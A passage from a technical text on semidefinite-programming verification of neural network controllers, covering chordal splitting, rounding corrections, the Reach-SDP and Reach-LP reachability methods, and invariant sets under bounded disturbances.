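$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, with a smallest eigenvalue of $1.5 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.086$, and its graph is a cycle of four nodes. A block for one edge has 1 or −1 off the diagonal, so its two diagonal entries must add up to at least 2. Four blocks need at least 8, but the diagonal of the matrix adds up to only 6.

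In a network with biases, the constant 1 is connected to every layer, and each clique consists of two neighbouring layers and the constant. For 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, one condition of size 425 becomes one of size 105 and five of size 129. Neighbouring cliques share a layer and the constant, and the solver must also compute how to divide the shared entries between them. Each overlap has 2,145 entries, so the five overlaps add more than 10,000 unknowns. The split therefore helps most with deep, narrow networks.

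### Whether the split loses tightness

If the claim limits only the action, the graph is a chain and the split is exact. A claim that relates the action to the measurement also connects the last layer to the first, turning the chain into a cycle. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, restore chordality by adding the last hidden layer to every clique. They prove that the resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, has a solution exactly when DeepSDP does, so it gives the same bounds.

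Xue and colleagues' faster version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, splits each of the larger cliques again by setting the entries between its last layer and its other layers to zero. Any certificate it finds is valid. They conjecture that it also finds one whenever Chordal-DeepSDP does, and they saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments. The printed formula also splits the final clique, which removes the entries that connect the last two hidden layers, so an implementer should leave that clique whole.

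The split is exact only in the sense that it gives the same bound as the unsplit LMI with the same constraints. Constraints between neurons in distant layers fill in the zeros that the split relies on, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out pairwise slope constraints for this reason. Constraints within a layer or between neighbouring layers keep those zeros in place. Removing neurons that are always active also fills in zeros, because the next layer then depends directly on an earlier one. Boyer and colleagues remove such neurons anyway and add constraints to make up for the products missing from their smaller matrices.

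### What the split gained

Xue and colleagues tested deep networks by chaining copies of a ReLU network that predicts the next state of a cart-pole system. Chaining three copies of a version with four hidden layers of 40 neurons each gives 12 hidden layers and a matrix of size 484. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on this network, even on a server with 692 gigabytes. With Chordal-DeepSDP-2, they extended the measurements to 30 copies, which have 4,800 hidden neurons in total.

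Using a package to replace the DeepSDP problem with its dual also often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster. This version was faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all of the larger tests, and faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 when the network was shallow enough. The speedup surprised Xue and colleagues because their solver already works on the problem and its dual together. They suspected that the solver's internal heuristics were the cause.

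The way the software counts constraints may explain the gain. If it sets an unknown semidefinite matrix equal to the weighted sum in the LMI, it creates one equation per independent entry. For a matrix of size 484, $m$ is then about 117,000, and a dense $m \times m$ system fills 110 gigabytes. In the dual form, $m$ is the number of multipliers, which is far smaller. Trying both forms is worthwhile before concluding that a network is too large.

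Newton and Papachristodoulou increased the size of random networks until the solver took more than 1,000 seconds. With constant multipliers, their split program was as accurate as DeepSDP and handled deeper networks. For ReLU networks with eight neurons per layer, DeepSDP performed well at low depth, but its running time grew faster with depth than the split program's. Quadratic multipliers gave tighter bounds but made the split program no faster than DeepSDP. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a result for an image classifier with two layers of 64 neurons, where using the zeros reduced computing time by two orders of magnitude.

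### When the matrix is almost negative semidefinite

Solvers compute with rounded numbers and stop when the error falls below a tolerance, so the matrix $M$ they return may have a largest eigenvalue $\varepsilon$ slightly above zero. The DeepSDP theorem then does not apply, but the bound is still usable after a small correction.

If no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $v^\top M v \le \varepsilon\, \|v\|^2$ for every $v$. Suppose that $\|v\|^2 \le R^2$ for every vector that the network can produce from the disturbance set. For these vectors,

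$$v^\top M_{\rm in}(P)\, v + v^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\, v + 2\big(c^\top f(x) - d\big) \le \varepsilon R^2 .$$

The first two terms are nonnegative as before, so

$$c^\top f(x) \le d + \tfrac12\, \varepsilon R^2 .$$

Interval bounds give the largest possible square of each input and each neuron output, and $R^2$ is the sum of these squares plus 1 for the constant.

For the two-neuron network with the bound $1 + \sqrt2$, rounding the certificate to three decimals gives multipliers of 1.707 and 0.707 for the inputs, 1.414 for each neuron, and $d = 2.414$. This $d$ is slightly below the smallest limit that the constraints can prove, so the matrix cannot be negative semidefinite, and its largest eigenvalue is about 0.000087. The inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the neuron outputs between 0 and 2, so $R^2 = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 11$. The correction is about 0.0005, and the rounded certificate proves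 a bound of 2.4145.

A solver may also return a slightly negative value, such as $-10^{-9}$, for a multiplier that should be nonnegative. The correction does not cover this case, because the proof needs the first two terms to be nonnegative. Setting such multipliers to zero and then computing $\varepsilon$ for the new matrix fixes the problem.

For $\tanh$ networks with inputs between −1 and 1, no entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $R^2$ is at most $N$. With $N = 425$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound rises by only 0.0002. ReLU outputs can be much larger: if 300 neurons can each output up to 100, $R^2$ is about three million, and the same $\varepsilon$ adds 1.5 to the bound. Dividing each entry of $v$ by its largest possible absolute value, and rescaling the matrix to match, brings $R^2$ back to at most $N$, but the eigenvalue must then be computed for the rescaled matrix.

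### Solvers for larger networks

The correction makes approximate solvers useful, since every choice of admissible multipliers gives a valid bound once $\varepsilon$ is known. One can even drop the LMI and minimise

$$d + \tfrac12 R^2 \max(0, \lambda_{\max}(M))$$

over the multipliers and $d$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This is a convex problem. Methods that find $\lambda_{\max}$ by repeatedly multiplying $M$ by a vector need only the network's weights and the multipliers, so they never have to store an $N \times N$ matrix.

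This is a first-order method, which uses only slopes and avoids solving the large linear system that each interior-point step requires. Another is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which alternates between satisfying the linear equations and making the matrices semidefinite by setting eigenvalues of the wrong sign to zero. Newton and Papachristodoulou note that CDCS, an ADMM solver that uses chordal splitting, scales better to large systems but often returns less accurate solutions.

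Low-rank solvers for the matrix relaxation write the unknown matrix as $G = VV^\top$, where $V$ has only a few columns, and search for $V$. This saves memory and makes $G$ positive semidefinite automatically, but the problem is no longer convex. Zheng and colleagues point out that convergence to the global optimum is guaranteed only under additional conditions. This is a serious drawback for verification because the relaxation maximises the output over all feasible matrices, and a search that stops early returns too small a maximum, which does not bound the network's output. A proof still requires finding multipliers and checking their eigenvalue.

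The largest networks in this line of work are not analyzed with one LMI for the whole network. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports results for models with 65,000 neurons and over two million parameters, for disturbances of bounded Euclidean length. At this size, a dense matrix with one row and one column per neuron would take about 34 gigabytes, and conventional SDP methods are infeasible. SDP-CROWN remains practical because it only propagates linear bounds through the layers.

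### Deep networks and vanishing interiors

Interior-point solvers also become less reliable numerically as networks get deeper. They work best when both the LMI and the matrix relaxation are strictly feasible, which for the relaxation means that some feasible matrix $G$ has only positive eigenvalues. If no such $G$ exists, the best limit may require arbitrarily large multipliers, which amplify rounding errors.

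Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how far a feasible matrix can be from singular. For ReLU classifiers with 20 neurons per layer, they maximized the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, using 512-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 64-bit. On handwritten digits, the maximum averaged about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for two layers and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ for eight. From ten layers on, it was zero within numerical error. The solver finished 98 percent of the cases with eight layers, 18 percent with ten, and none with sixteen.

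Narrow neuron ranges can contribute to this. If a neuron's output lies between $l$ and $u$, its variance under the relaxation is at most $(u-l)^2/4$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ cannot exceed that variance. So a range of width 0.0001 keeps the eigenvalue at or below $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

Ueda and colleagues propose five remedies, which together solved 88 percent of the problems that existing methods could not. They also conclude that the usual upper and lower bounds on ReLU outputs bring no benefit and make the problem harder to solve. The effect of dropping these bounds on tightness is worth checking, since the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues became much weaker without them. Networks with few layers can also be affected, as Ueda and colleagues found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero in benchmark networks with two to nine layers of 100 neurons. The risk grows when an analysis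 chains many copies of a network together.

### Checking the result without trusting the solver

Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, so a failed or inaccurate solver run need not lead to a false safety claim. The weights and the solver's multipliers are floating-point numbers, which are exact fractions, so a separate program can rebuild $M$ without rounding. The program then picks an $\varepsilon$ slightly above the computed eigenvalue and tests whether $\varepsilon I - M$ is positive definite, for example by factoring it as $LDL^\top$ with $L$ triangular and $D$ diagonal. If all diagonal entries of $D$ are positive, this proves the bound $d + \tfrac12 \varepsilon R^2$.

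Exact fractions can become very long in large matrices. Interval arithmetic avoids this by computing a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. If the lower limits of all entries of $D$ are positive, the proof holds despite the rounding. For $N = 425$, the factorisation takes about 26 million arithmetic operations, which add negligible time to a solver run of several minutes.

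This check covers only the final matrix inequality. The pre-activation bounds also need outward rounding, and the constraints on the activation function need their own proof. Khalife and colleagues verified their constraints for a saturating actuator in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after checking every logical step. Their Frama-C checks can also account for floating-point errors, but they have left the extension of their verification process to these errors for future work. These checks cover the activation constraints, not the LMI for a whole network.

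### Rounding in the deployed controller

The certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers, but the controller's processor rounds after every operation. Let the vector $e^k$ bound the difference between the computed and the exact outputs of layer $k$, and let $r^k$ bound the new rounding error in the next layer. ReLU and $\tanh$ never increase a difference, so

$$e^{k+1} \le |W^k|\, e^k + r^k ,$$

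where $|W^k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the same step to the output layer gives a bound $\delta$ on the error of the control action, and the certified limit for a single output becomes $d + \delta$.

With 32-bit numbers, $\delta$ is usually small. For example, if the absolute values of 64 products and a bias add up to 20, the rounding error in their sum is at most about 0.00008. For $\tanh$, $r^k$ must also include the error of the library function.

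Many embedded processors use 8-bit integers. Converting the weights to this format changes the network, so the LMI must contain the converted weights, not the trained ones. Rounding the neuron outputs adds further error. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, each $\tanh$ output can be off by up to 0.004. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to 10, the control action can then be off by up to 0.04.

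## Following the closed loop step by step

A limit on the control action does not by itself keep the plant safe. Consider a cart whose position $p$ must stay between −5 and 5. Once per second, its controller sets an acceleration $u$ between −1 and 1:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + \tfrac12 u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t .$$

At $p_t = 4.9$ and $v_t = 1$, the next position is $5.9 + \tfrac12 u_t$, which is at least 5.4 for every permitted action. The cart would run off the end of its track even though a certificate for the network's output at this instant would succeed. The controller should have braked earlier, so a safety proof must cover the plant and the network together over several time steps.

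### Reachable sets

Let $F$ be one evaluation of the network followed by one step of the plant, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. If the plant can start anywhere in a set $\mathcal{R}_0$, the states that can occur at later steps form the reachable sets

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = F(\mathcal{R}_t).$$

A reach-avoid claim names a goal set $\mathcal{G}$ and forbidden sets $\mathcal{A}_t$, and requires that

$$\mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathcal{G}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_t \cap \mathcal{A}_t = \emptyset \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, N .$$

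For the cart, $\mathcal{A}_t$ contains all positions beyond ±5, and $\mathcal{G}$ could be a small region around the middle of the track. Computing exact reachable sets is generally intractable, so one checks both conditions on over-approximations $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$ instead.

The claim covers only the sampling instants up to step $N$. A real plant could cross a limit and return between two of these instants, so the limits need a margin for that motion.

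### One step of Reach-SDP

Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, applies to linear plants

$$s_{t+1} = A_t s_t + B_t u_t + g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is a known input such as gravity. The network receives the exact state, and the actuator clips its output to the range from $\underline{u}$ to $\bar{u}$. Clipping is nonlinear, but two extra ReLU layers reproduce it exactly:

$$y^{\rm lo} = \max(0,\, f(s_t) - \underline{u}), \qquad y^{\rm hi} = \max(0,\, \bar{u} - \underline{u} - y^{\rm lo}), \qquad u_t = \bar{u} - y^{\rm hi} .$$

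For example, with limits of ±1, a network output of 1.3 gives $y^{\rm lo} = 2.3$, $y^{\rm hi} = 0$ and $u_t = 1$. An output of −1.4 gives $y^{\rm lo} = 0$, $y^{\rm hi} = 2$ and $u_t = -1$. The usual ReLU constraints describe both layers, whatever activation function the rest of the network uses.

The stacked vector is now $v = (s_t, x^1, \dots, x^\ell, y^{\rm lo}, y^{\rm hi}, 1)$. The next state is an affine function of its entries:

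$$E_{\rm out} = \begin{bmatrix} A_t & 0 & \cdots & 0 & -B_t & B_t \bar{u} + g_t \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E_{\rm out}\, v = (s_{t+1}, 1).$$

Hu and colleagues store $u_t$ itself in $v$, which changes the entries but not the bound. The rest of the certificate has the same form as in DeepSDP. $P$ describes the current set $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$, $Q$ describes the neurons, and the claim $c^\top s_{t+1} \le d$ has the matrix

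$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & c \\ c^\top & -2d \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0$, every state in $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$ leads to a next state with $c^\top s_{t+1} \le d$, by the same proof as for the network's output. Minimising $d$ for several directions $c$ gives a polytope, and the Schur complement from the earlier output bounds gives an ellipsoid. The resulting set, $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_{t+1}$, is the starting set for the next step.

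Having the plant in the same LMI as the network matters because the action depends on the state. Take the plant $s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t$ and the network

$$u = -\tfrac12 y_1 + \tfrac12 y_2, \qquad y_1 = \max(0, s), \quad y_2 = \max(0, -s),$$

which computes $u = -\tfrac12 s$. The closed loop halves the state at every step. If we only know that $|s_t| \le 1$ and $|u_t| \le \tfrac12$, however, the next state could be as large as 1.5. Repeating this for five steps gives a bound of 7.6, while the true bound is 0.03. The combined certificate loses nothing:

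$$\tfrac12(1 - s^2) + y_2(-s - y_2) + (y_1 - s) + 2\big(s_{t+1} - \tfrac12\big) = -\tfrac12(s + y_2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12 y_2^2 .$$

It proves $s_{t+1} \le \tfrac12$, and by symmetry $s_{t+1} \ge -\tfrac12$.

### Adding measurement errors and disturbances

In the published version, the starting set is the only source of uncertainty. A direct extension covers an unknown measurement error $e_t$ and an unknown disturbance $w_t$ on the plant:

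$$s_{t+1} = A_t s_t + B_t u_t + g_t + w_t, \qquad x_t = s_t + e_t .$$

Both unknowns join the stacked vector, $v = (s_t, e_t, w_t, x^1, \dots, x^\ell, y^{\rm lo}, y^{\rm hi}, 1)$, and each gets its own set constraint with its own multipliers. The first layer now computes $W^0 s_t + W^0 e_t + b^0$, so the first row of $E_{\rm mid}$ contains $W^0$ twice. In $E_{\rm out}$, an identity matrix in the column of $w_t$ adds the disturbance to the next state. The LMI becomes

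$$M_{\rm in}(P_s) + M_{\rm in}(P_e) + M_{\rm in}(P_w) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0 ,$$

where each input term selects its own part of $v$. The proof carries over because the two new terms are nonnegative for all permitted errors and disturbances. The pre-activation bounds must also cover all inputs $s_t + e_t$, because bounds computed for $s_t$ alone could be false.

In the example above, let $|e| \le 0.1$ and $|w| \le 0.05$. Then $s_{t+1} = \tfrac12 s - \tfrac12 e + w$, with a true maximum of 0.6. The extended certificate proves exactly this value:

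$$\tfrac12(1 - s^2) + 5(0.01 - e^2) + 20(0.0025 - w^2) + \tfrac{10}{9}\, y_2(-s - e - y_2) + (y_1 - s - e) + 2(s_{t+1} - 0.6) \le 0 .$$

The terms in $y_1$ cancel, leaving a concave quadratic function whose maximum is zero, at $s = 1$, $e = -0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $y_2 = 0$. Over the next steps, the true bound falls to 0.4, then 0.3, and approaches 0.2, where new errors offset the controller's corrections.

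The recursion allows any permitted error at each step, so it covers coordinated sequences like the one Wang and colleagues used to excite the resonance of a cart-pole loop. It also covers a constant calibration error, but somewhat conservatively, because it lets the error change from step to step. Treating the constant error as an additional state with $e_{t+1} = e_t$ avoids this conservatism if the sets preserve the relation between $e_t$ and $s_t$.

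### The two experiments of 2020

Hu and colleagues' first experiment used the cart from the start of this section, a double integrator, as its plant. They also limited its velocity to ±1. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons on 2,420 examples from a model predictive controller. The cart started at positions from 2.5 to 3, with velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. The claim was that its position and velocity would both be within ±0.25 after six steps, without the cart ever leaving its limits.

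Each reachable set had eight faces, which bounded $p$, $v$, $p + v$ and $p - v$ from both sides. The proof therefore required 48 SDPs, each with a matrix of size 20. It succeeded, and the computed sets were close to the exact ones.

The second plant was a quadrotor whose state consisted of three positions and three velocities. Its accelerations depend on the tangents of the pitch and roll angles, and Hu and colleagues made the model linear by treating these tangents and the thrust as the control inputs. The network had two layers of 32 ReLUs. The starting set was an ellipsoid around the position (4.7, 4.7, 3) with radii of 0.05 for the positions and 0.01 for the velocities. After ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the position had to lie in the box $[3.7, 4.1] \times [2.5, 3.5] \times [1.2, 2.6]$.

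Hu and colleagues enclosed each reachable set in an ellipsoid because good face directions are hard to choose in six dimensions. Each step requires solving one SDP with a matrix of size 77. They report that the method verified the specification, and their plots show the sets inside the position limit of 5.

The printed specification also limits every velocity to ±1. That limit cannot have held, because the second coordinate has to fall from about 4.7 to at most 3.5 within one second, which requires an average speed of about 1.2. The experiment therefore supports the claims about position but not the velocity limits.

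### How errors accumulate

Each $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$ contains some states that the plant cannot reach, and the next step propagates these along with the reachable ones. The wrapping effect that widens interval bounds from layer to layer therefore also acts from one time step to the next. For example, suppose the closed loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by a fifth. After eight steps, a starting square with half-width 1 has a half-width of $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. If we enclose it in an upright box after each step, the half-width grows to 2.68 instead, even though the loop is stable.

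Adding faces that bound sums and differences avoids the loss in this example, as it does between layers. A circle around the starting square is too large at first, but it then shrinks by a fifth per step, as the true set does. In a real loop, the network bends the sets, and no fixed shape fits all of them.

Another remedy is to bound the state several steps ahead without computing the sets in between. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) suggest this as future work. To do this with an LMI, one would put the neurons from all the steps into the same vector $v$. The bound after eight steps in the rotation example would then be exact.

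The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which grows from 77 to 707 when it covers all ten steps of the quadrotor. If the number of multipliers grows in proportion, one solver iteration takes about 7,000 times as long. Splitting the matrix along the layers would help, but less than for a network alone. The state $s_t$ affects $s_{t+1}$ directly as well as through the network, so every block for that time step has to include it.

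Partitioning divides $\mathcal{R}_0$ into cells, computes a separate sequence of sets for each cell and takes the union of the sets at each step. As in branch and bound, smaller cells make each step more precise, and here the gain carries over to all later steps. The cells can be processed in parallel, but dividing each state's range into four parts gives 16 cells for the cart and 4,096 for the quadrotor.

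Everett and colleagues therefore also use simulations to decide where to split. They run the system from random starting states and record the range of the samples at each step. The algorithm repeatedly bisects the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond these ranges. The samples only guide the splitting, so the result remains a valid over-approximation.

### A faster method with linear bounds

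Everett and colleagues' own method, Reach-LP, replaces the SDP with linear bounds. CROWN provides two affine functions of the measurement, one above and one below the network's output. For a direction $c$, the sign of each entry of $c^\top B$ determines which of the two gives the worst case for that action. Let $K$ and $k$ hold the slopes and offsets chosen in this way. Then

$$c^\top s_{t+1} \le c^\top (A + BK)\, s_t + c^\top B K\, e_t + c^\top w_t + c^\top (B k + g_t).$$

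If the states, errors and disturbances lie in boxes, the maximum of the right-hand side is its value at the centres plus, for each unknown, the absolute value of its coefficient times the half-width of its interval. In the one-dimensional example without noise, a possible upper bound is $u \le \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 s$. This gives $s_{t+1} \le \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s \le \tfrac12$, which is exact.

The printed formula for the disturbance term takes the signs for $w$ from $c^\top B$ when it should take them from $c$. With $c = 1$, $B = -1$ and $|w| \le 0.1$, it adds −0.1 instead of 0.1, so an implementation that copies the formula may produce a false bound.

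The comparison with Reach-SDP used the double integrator and a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons each. Excess area is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1. The partitioned versions use 16 cells.

| Method | Time (s) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN bounds on the action, plant separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Simulation-guided intervals, plant separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
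| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.263 | 34 |

The first two rows show how much is lost by bounding the action separately from the state. Everett and colleagues report that their method is five times tighter than Reach-SDP and 150 times faster, and the table gives ratios of about 6 and 160. These figures compare partitioned Reach-LP with unpartitioned Reach-SDP. When both are partitioned, Reach-SDP's excess area is about a third of Reach-LP's, but it takes 2,500 times as long. The gain in tightness comes from partitioning, which is practical because the linear bounds are fast to compute.

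The conference version, Everett, Habibi and How (2021), *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, reported a tenfold gain in tightness in half the time. In that version, the two partitioned methods were almost equally tight, with excess areas of 19.35 for Reach-SDP and 19.87 for Reach-LP. Every bound was computed with a linear-programming solver. The closed formula gives the same sets more than ten times as fast.

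The difference in speed between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP grows with network depth. For networks with ten layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. Reach-LP also handled a model of a space station component with 270 states and three control inputs in about 25 seconds. These tests do not show how tight the two methods' bounds are on wide networks, where joint constraints on the neurons help most. They also use Reach-SDP with axis-aligned boxes, although Everett and colleagues note that better face directions would improve both methods.

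For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues added a measurement error of up to 0.001 and a disturbance of up to 0.005 to each of the six states. Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds to bound the states over 12 steps (1.2 seconds). Everett and colleagues consider its guarantee under worst-case noise an advantage over Reach-SDP. The extended LMI above gives Reach-SDP the same guarantee, but Reach-LP is still faster.

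### Working backwards from an obstacle

Even with accurate bounds, forward sets can fail to prove safety. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the proof fails even if every trajectory is safe.

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the obstacle instead and compute the states from which the network would steer the robot into it. If none of these is a possible starting state, the robot is safe. Pushing a set backwards through a network is difficult because a ReLU output of zero could come from any negative pre-activation. They avoid this by first finding, without using the network, all states from which some permitted action leads into the obstacle. They then use ordinary forward bounds on the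 network over that region to rule out states where it would not choose such an action.

Whether the computed set should overestimate or underestimate the true one depends on the claim. The set must contain every dangerous state if the claim is about avoiding an obstacle, but only states that are certain to reach the goal if the claim is about reaching one. Everett and colleagues compute sets of the second kind.

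### Nonlinear plants

Extra variables let the quadratic framework handle polynomial plants. For a cubic term $p^3$, one adds $r = p^2$ to the stacked vector. Both this equation and $p^3 = pr$ are quadratic, so the cubic term can appear in the claim about the next state. Everett and colleagues use the same substitution, but combine a semidefinite relaxation of the plant with linear bounds on the network. They tested this method over six steps on a Duffing oscillator, a spring-mass system whose spring force has a cubic term. The computed sets contained all simulated states but were looser than those for linear plants.

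A more recent method, presented in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025), handles general nonlinear plants and measurement errors without propagating sets. It places a grid over the state space and assigns each point a value. The value is how close the system, starting from that point, comes to the failure region within the time horizon under the worst sequence of errors and disturbances. A partial differential equation determines how the values change as the horizon grows. States with a positive value are safe.

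For each grid point $s$, α,β-CROWN bounds the network's action over all measurements $s + e$, and the method assumes that any action within these bounds can occur. DeepSDP could also supply the bounds, but a grid with 100 points for each of three states has a million points. At one second per SDP, computing only the upper or only the lower bounds would take more than eleven days, whereas α,β-CROWN needed 17 seconds.

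Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets, on a simulated rover that steers around an obstacle. The controller had two layers of 128 ReLUs, and its measurements could be off by up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. Both tools computed the states from which a collision is possible. NNV's region was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

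Lin and colleagues attribute this growth to errors that accumulate from step to step. Enclosing the sets in a box after each step explains only part of the gap, since NNV's ratio at one second was 2.38 with the boxes and 2.04 without them. The version without boxes became intractable for longer horizons.

In the grid method, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of states, so the six-state quadrotor would need a trillion at the same resolution. Solving the differential equation numerically also introduces discretisation errors, which a strict proof would have to bound.

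All these methods take the bound on the measurement error as given. In another case study, Lin and colleagues estimated it for an aircraft that taxis along a runway while a neural network infers its position and heading from camera images. They could verify that the controller was safe from the starting state for error bounds that covered 99.68 percent of the errors in a test set. When the bounds covered 99.7 percent, the same controller was unsafe in the worst case, but other settings of its two gains were still safe.

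## Safety for all time under persistent disturbances

Reachable sets prove safety only up to the last step computed, but a controller may run for months. An invariant set removes the time limit. Let $F(s, w)$ be the next state of the closed loop, where $w$ contains all disturbances, including the measurement error. A set $\mathcal{E}$ is invariant if

$$F(s, w) \in \mathcal{E} \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{E} \text{ and every permitted } w .$$

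If the plant's state starts in $\mathcal{E}$, it is still in $\mathcal{E}$ after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. If $\mathcal{E}$ also lies inside the safe region, the one-step proof shows that the plant stays safe for all time under any sequence of bounded disturbances.

An invariant set can be easy to find. For the earlier loop $s_{t+1} = \tfrac12 s_t - \tfrac12 e_t + w_t$, with $|e_t| \le 0.1$ and $|w_t| \le 0.05$, the interval $|s| \le r$ is invariant if $\tfrac12 r + 0.1 \le r$, which means $r \ge 0.2$. The step-by-step bounds approached 0.2 but never reached it.

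### Testing a box

Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP to look for an invariant box around the network that imitates a model predictive controller. The plant is

$$s_{t+1} = 1.2 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} s_t + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix} u_t ,$$

with both states limited to ±5 and the action to ±1. They evaluated the predictive controller at 6,284 random states and trained the network on the results. As in Reach-SDP, two further ReLU layers clip the action.

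The test takes a candidate box $|s_i| \le \epsilon$, bounds the next state in several directions with one SDP each, and checks whether the resulting polytope lies inside the box. For a box in two dimensions, four directions are enough. The largest box that passed had $\epsilon = 0.65$.

The certified box is small compared with the limits of ±5, but it has at least 91 percent of the width of the largest box of this shape that any controller with these actuator limits could keep invariant. At the corner $s = (\epsilon, \epsilon)$, the first state becomes $2.4\epsilon + u$, which is at least $2.4\epsilon - 1$. It stays within $\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon \le 1/1.4 \approx 0.714$. An invariant set of a different shape could contain many more states.

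The example has no disturbance, but the same corner limits how large a disturbance the box could tolerate. With $\epsilon = 0.65$, full braking from that corner brings the first state to 0.56, which is 0.09 inside the boundary. If a persistent disturbance could add 0.1 to that state, no controller could guarantee that it stays in the box.

A box can also fail the test even when the loop is harmless. For example, the earlier loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth. After one step, the corners of a square with half-width 1 reach 1.13 along the axes, but after two steps the whole square is back inside its original boundary. In such a case, the union of the square and its image after one step is invariant, and one can prove this with exact or sufficiently tight reachable sets. A circle needs no such union because it passes the one-step test.

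### An ellipsoid under bounded disturbances

An LMI can search for the shape of an invariant ellipsoid instead of testing a given one. Let the plant be

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t + B_w w_t, \qquad w_t^\top w_t \le 1 ,$$

where $B_w$ contains the size of the disturbance. The candidate set is $s^\top P s \le 1$, where $P$ is now the unknown positive definite matrix that determines the ellipsoid's shape. The claim is that $s_t^\top P s_t \le 1$ and $w_t^\top w_t \le 1$ together imply $s_{t+1}^\top P s_{t+1} \le 1$.

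By the S-procedure, it is enough to find multipliers $\alpha, \beta \ge 0$ and a valid neuron matrix $Q$ such that

$$s_{t+1}^\top P s_{t+1} - 1 + \alpha\,(1 - s_t^\top P s_t) + \beta\,(1 - w_t^\top w_t) + \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \le 0$$

for all values of $s_t$, $w_t$ and the neuron outputs $y$. As in the extended version of Reach-SDP, the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the pre-activations $z$ are affine functions of these variables, and a measurement error $D_w w_t$ enters through $z$.

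Suppose that the equilibrium is at zero and that the neuron constraints are sectors through the origin, which have no constant or linear terms. Setting all variables to zero then shows that $\alpha + \beta \le 1$. Choosing $\beta = 1 - \alpha$ loses nothing, because a larger $\beta$ only makes the left-hand side smaller in $w_t$. On real trajectories, the neuron term is nonnegative, and with $V(s) = s^\top P s$ the certificate gives

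$$V(s_{t+1}) \le \alpha V(s_t) + (1 - \alpha)\, w_t^\top w_t .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers that are at most 1, so $V(s_{t+1})$ is also at most 1. If the neuron constraints also hold outside the ellipsoid, a state that starts outside approaches the ellipsoid, because $V - 1$ is multiplied by at most $\alpha$ at each step.

The inequality is not an LMI in all its unknowns because the term $\alpha P$ is a product of two of them. Fixing either $\alpha$ or $P$ makes it an LMI in the other and the remaining multipliers. The usual approach is to try a grid of values for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and solve one SDP for each.

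A single $\tanh$ neuron shows how much the choice matters. Let

$$s_{t+1} = 1.2\, s_t - \tanh(s_t) + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1 .$$

The plant alone would grow by 20 percent per step. For $|s| \le 1$, the ratio $\tanh(s)/s$ lies between 0.762 and 1, so without the disturbance the next state is at most $c = 0.438$ times the current one. For a fixed $\alpha$ between $c^2$ and 1, the smallest interval that the LMI can certify has the half-width

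$$r = 0.1\, \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha - c^2)(1 - \alpha)}} .$$

This gives 0.57 for $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.36 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.178 for the best value, $\alpha = c$.

### Bounds that must hold on the set being sought

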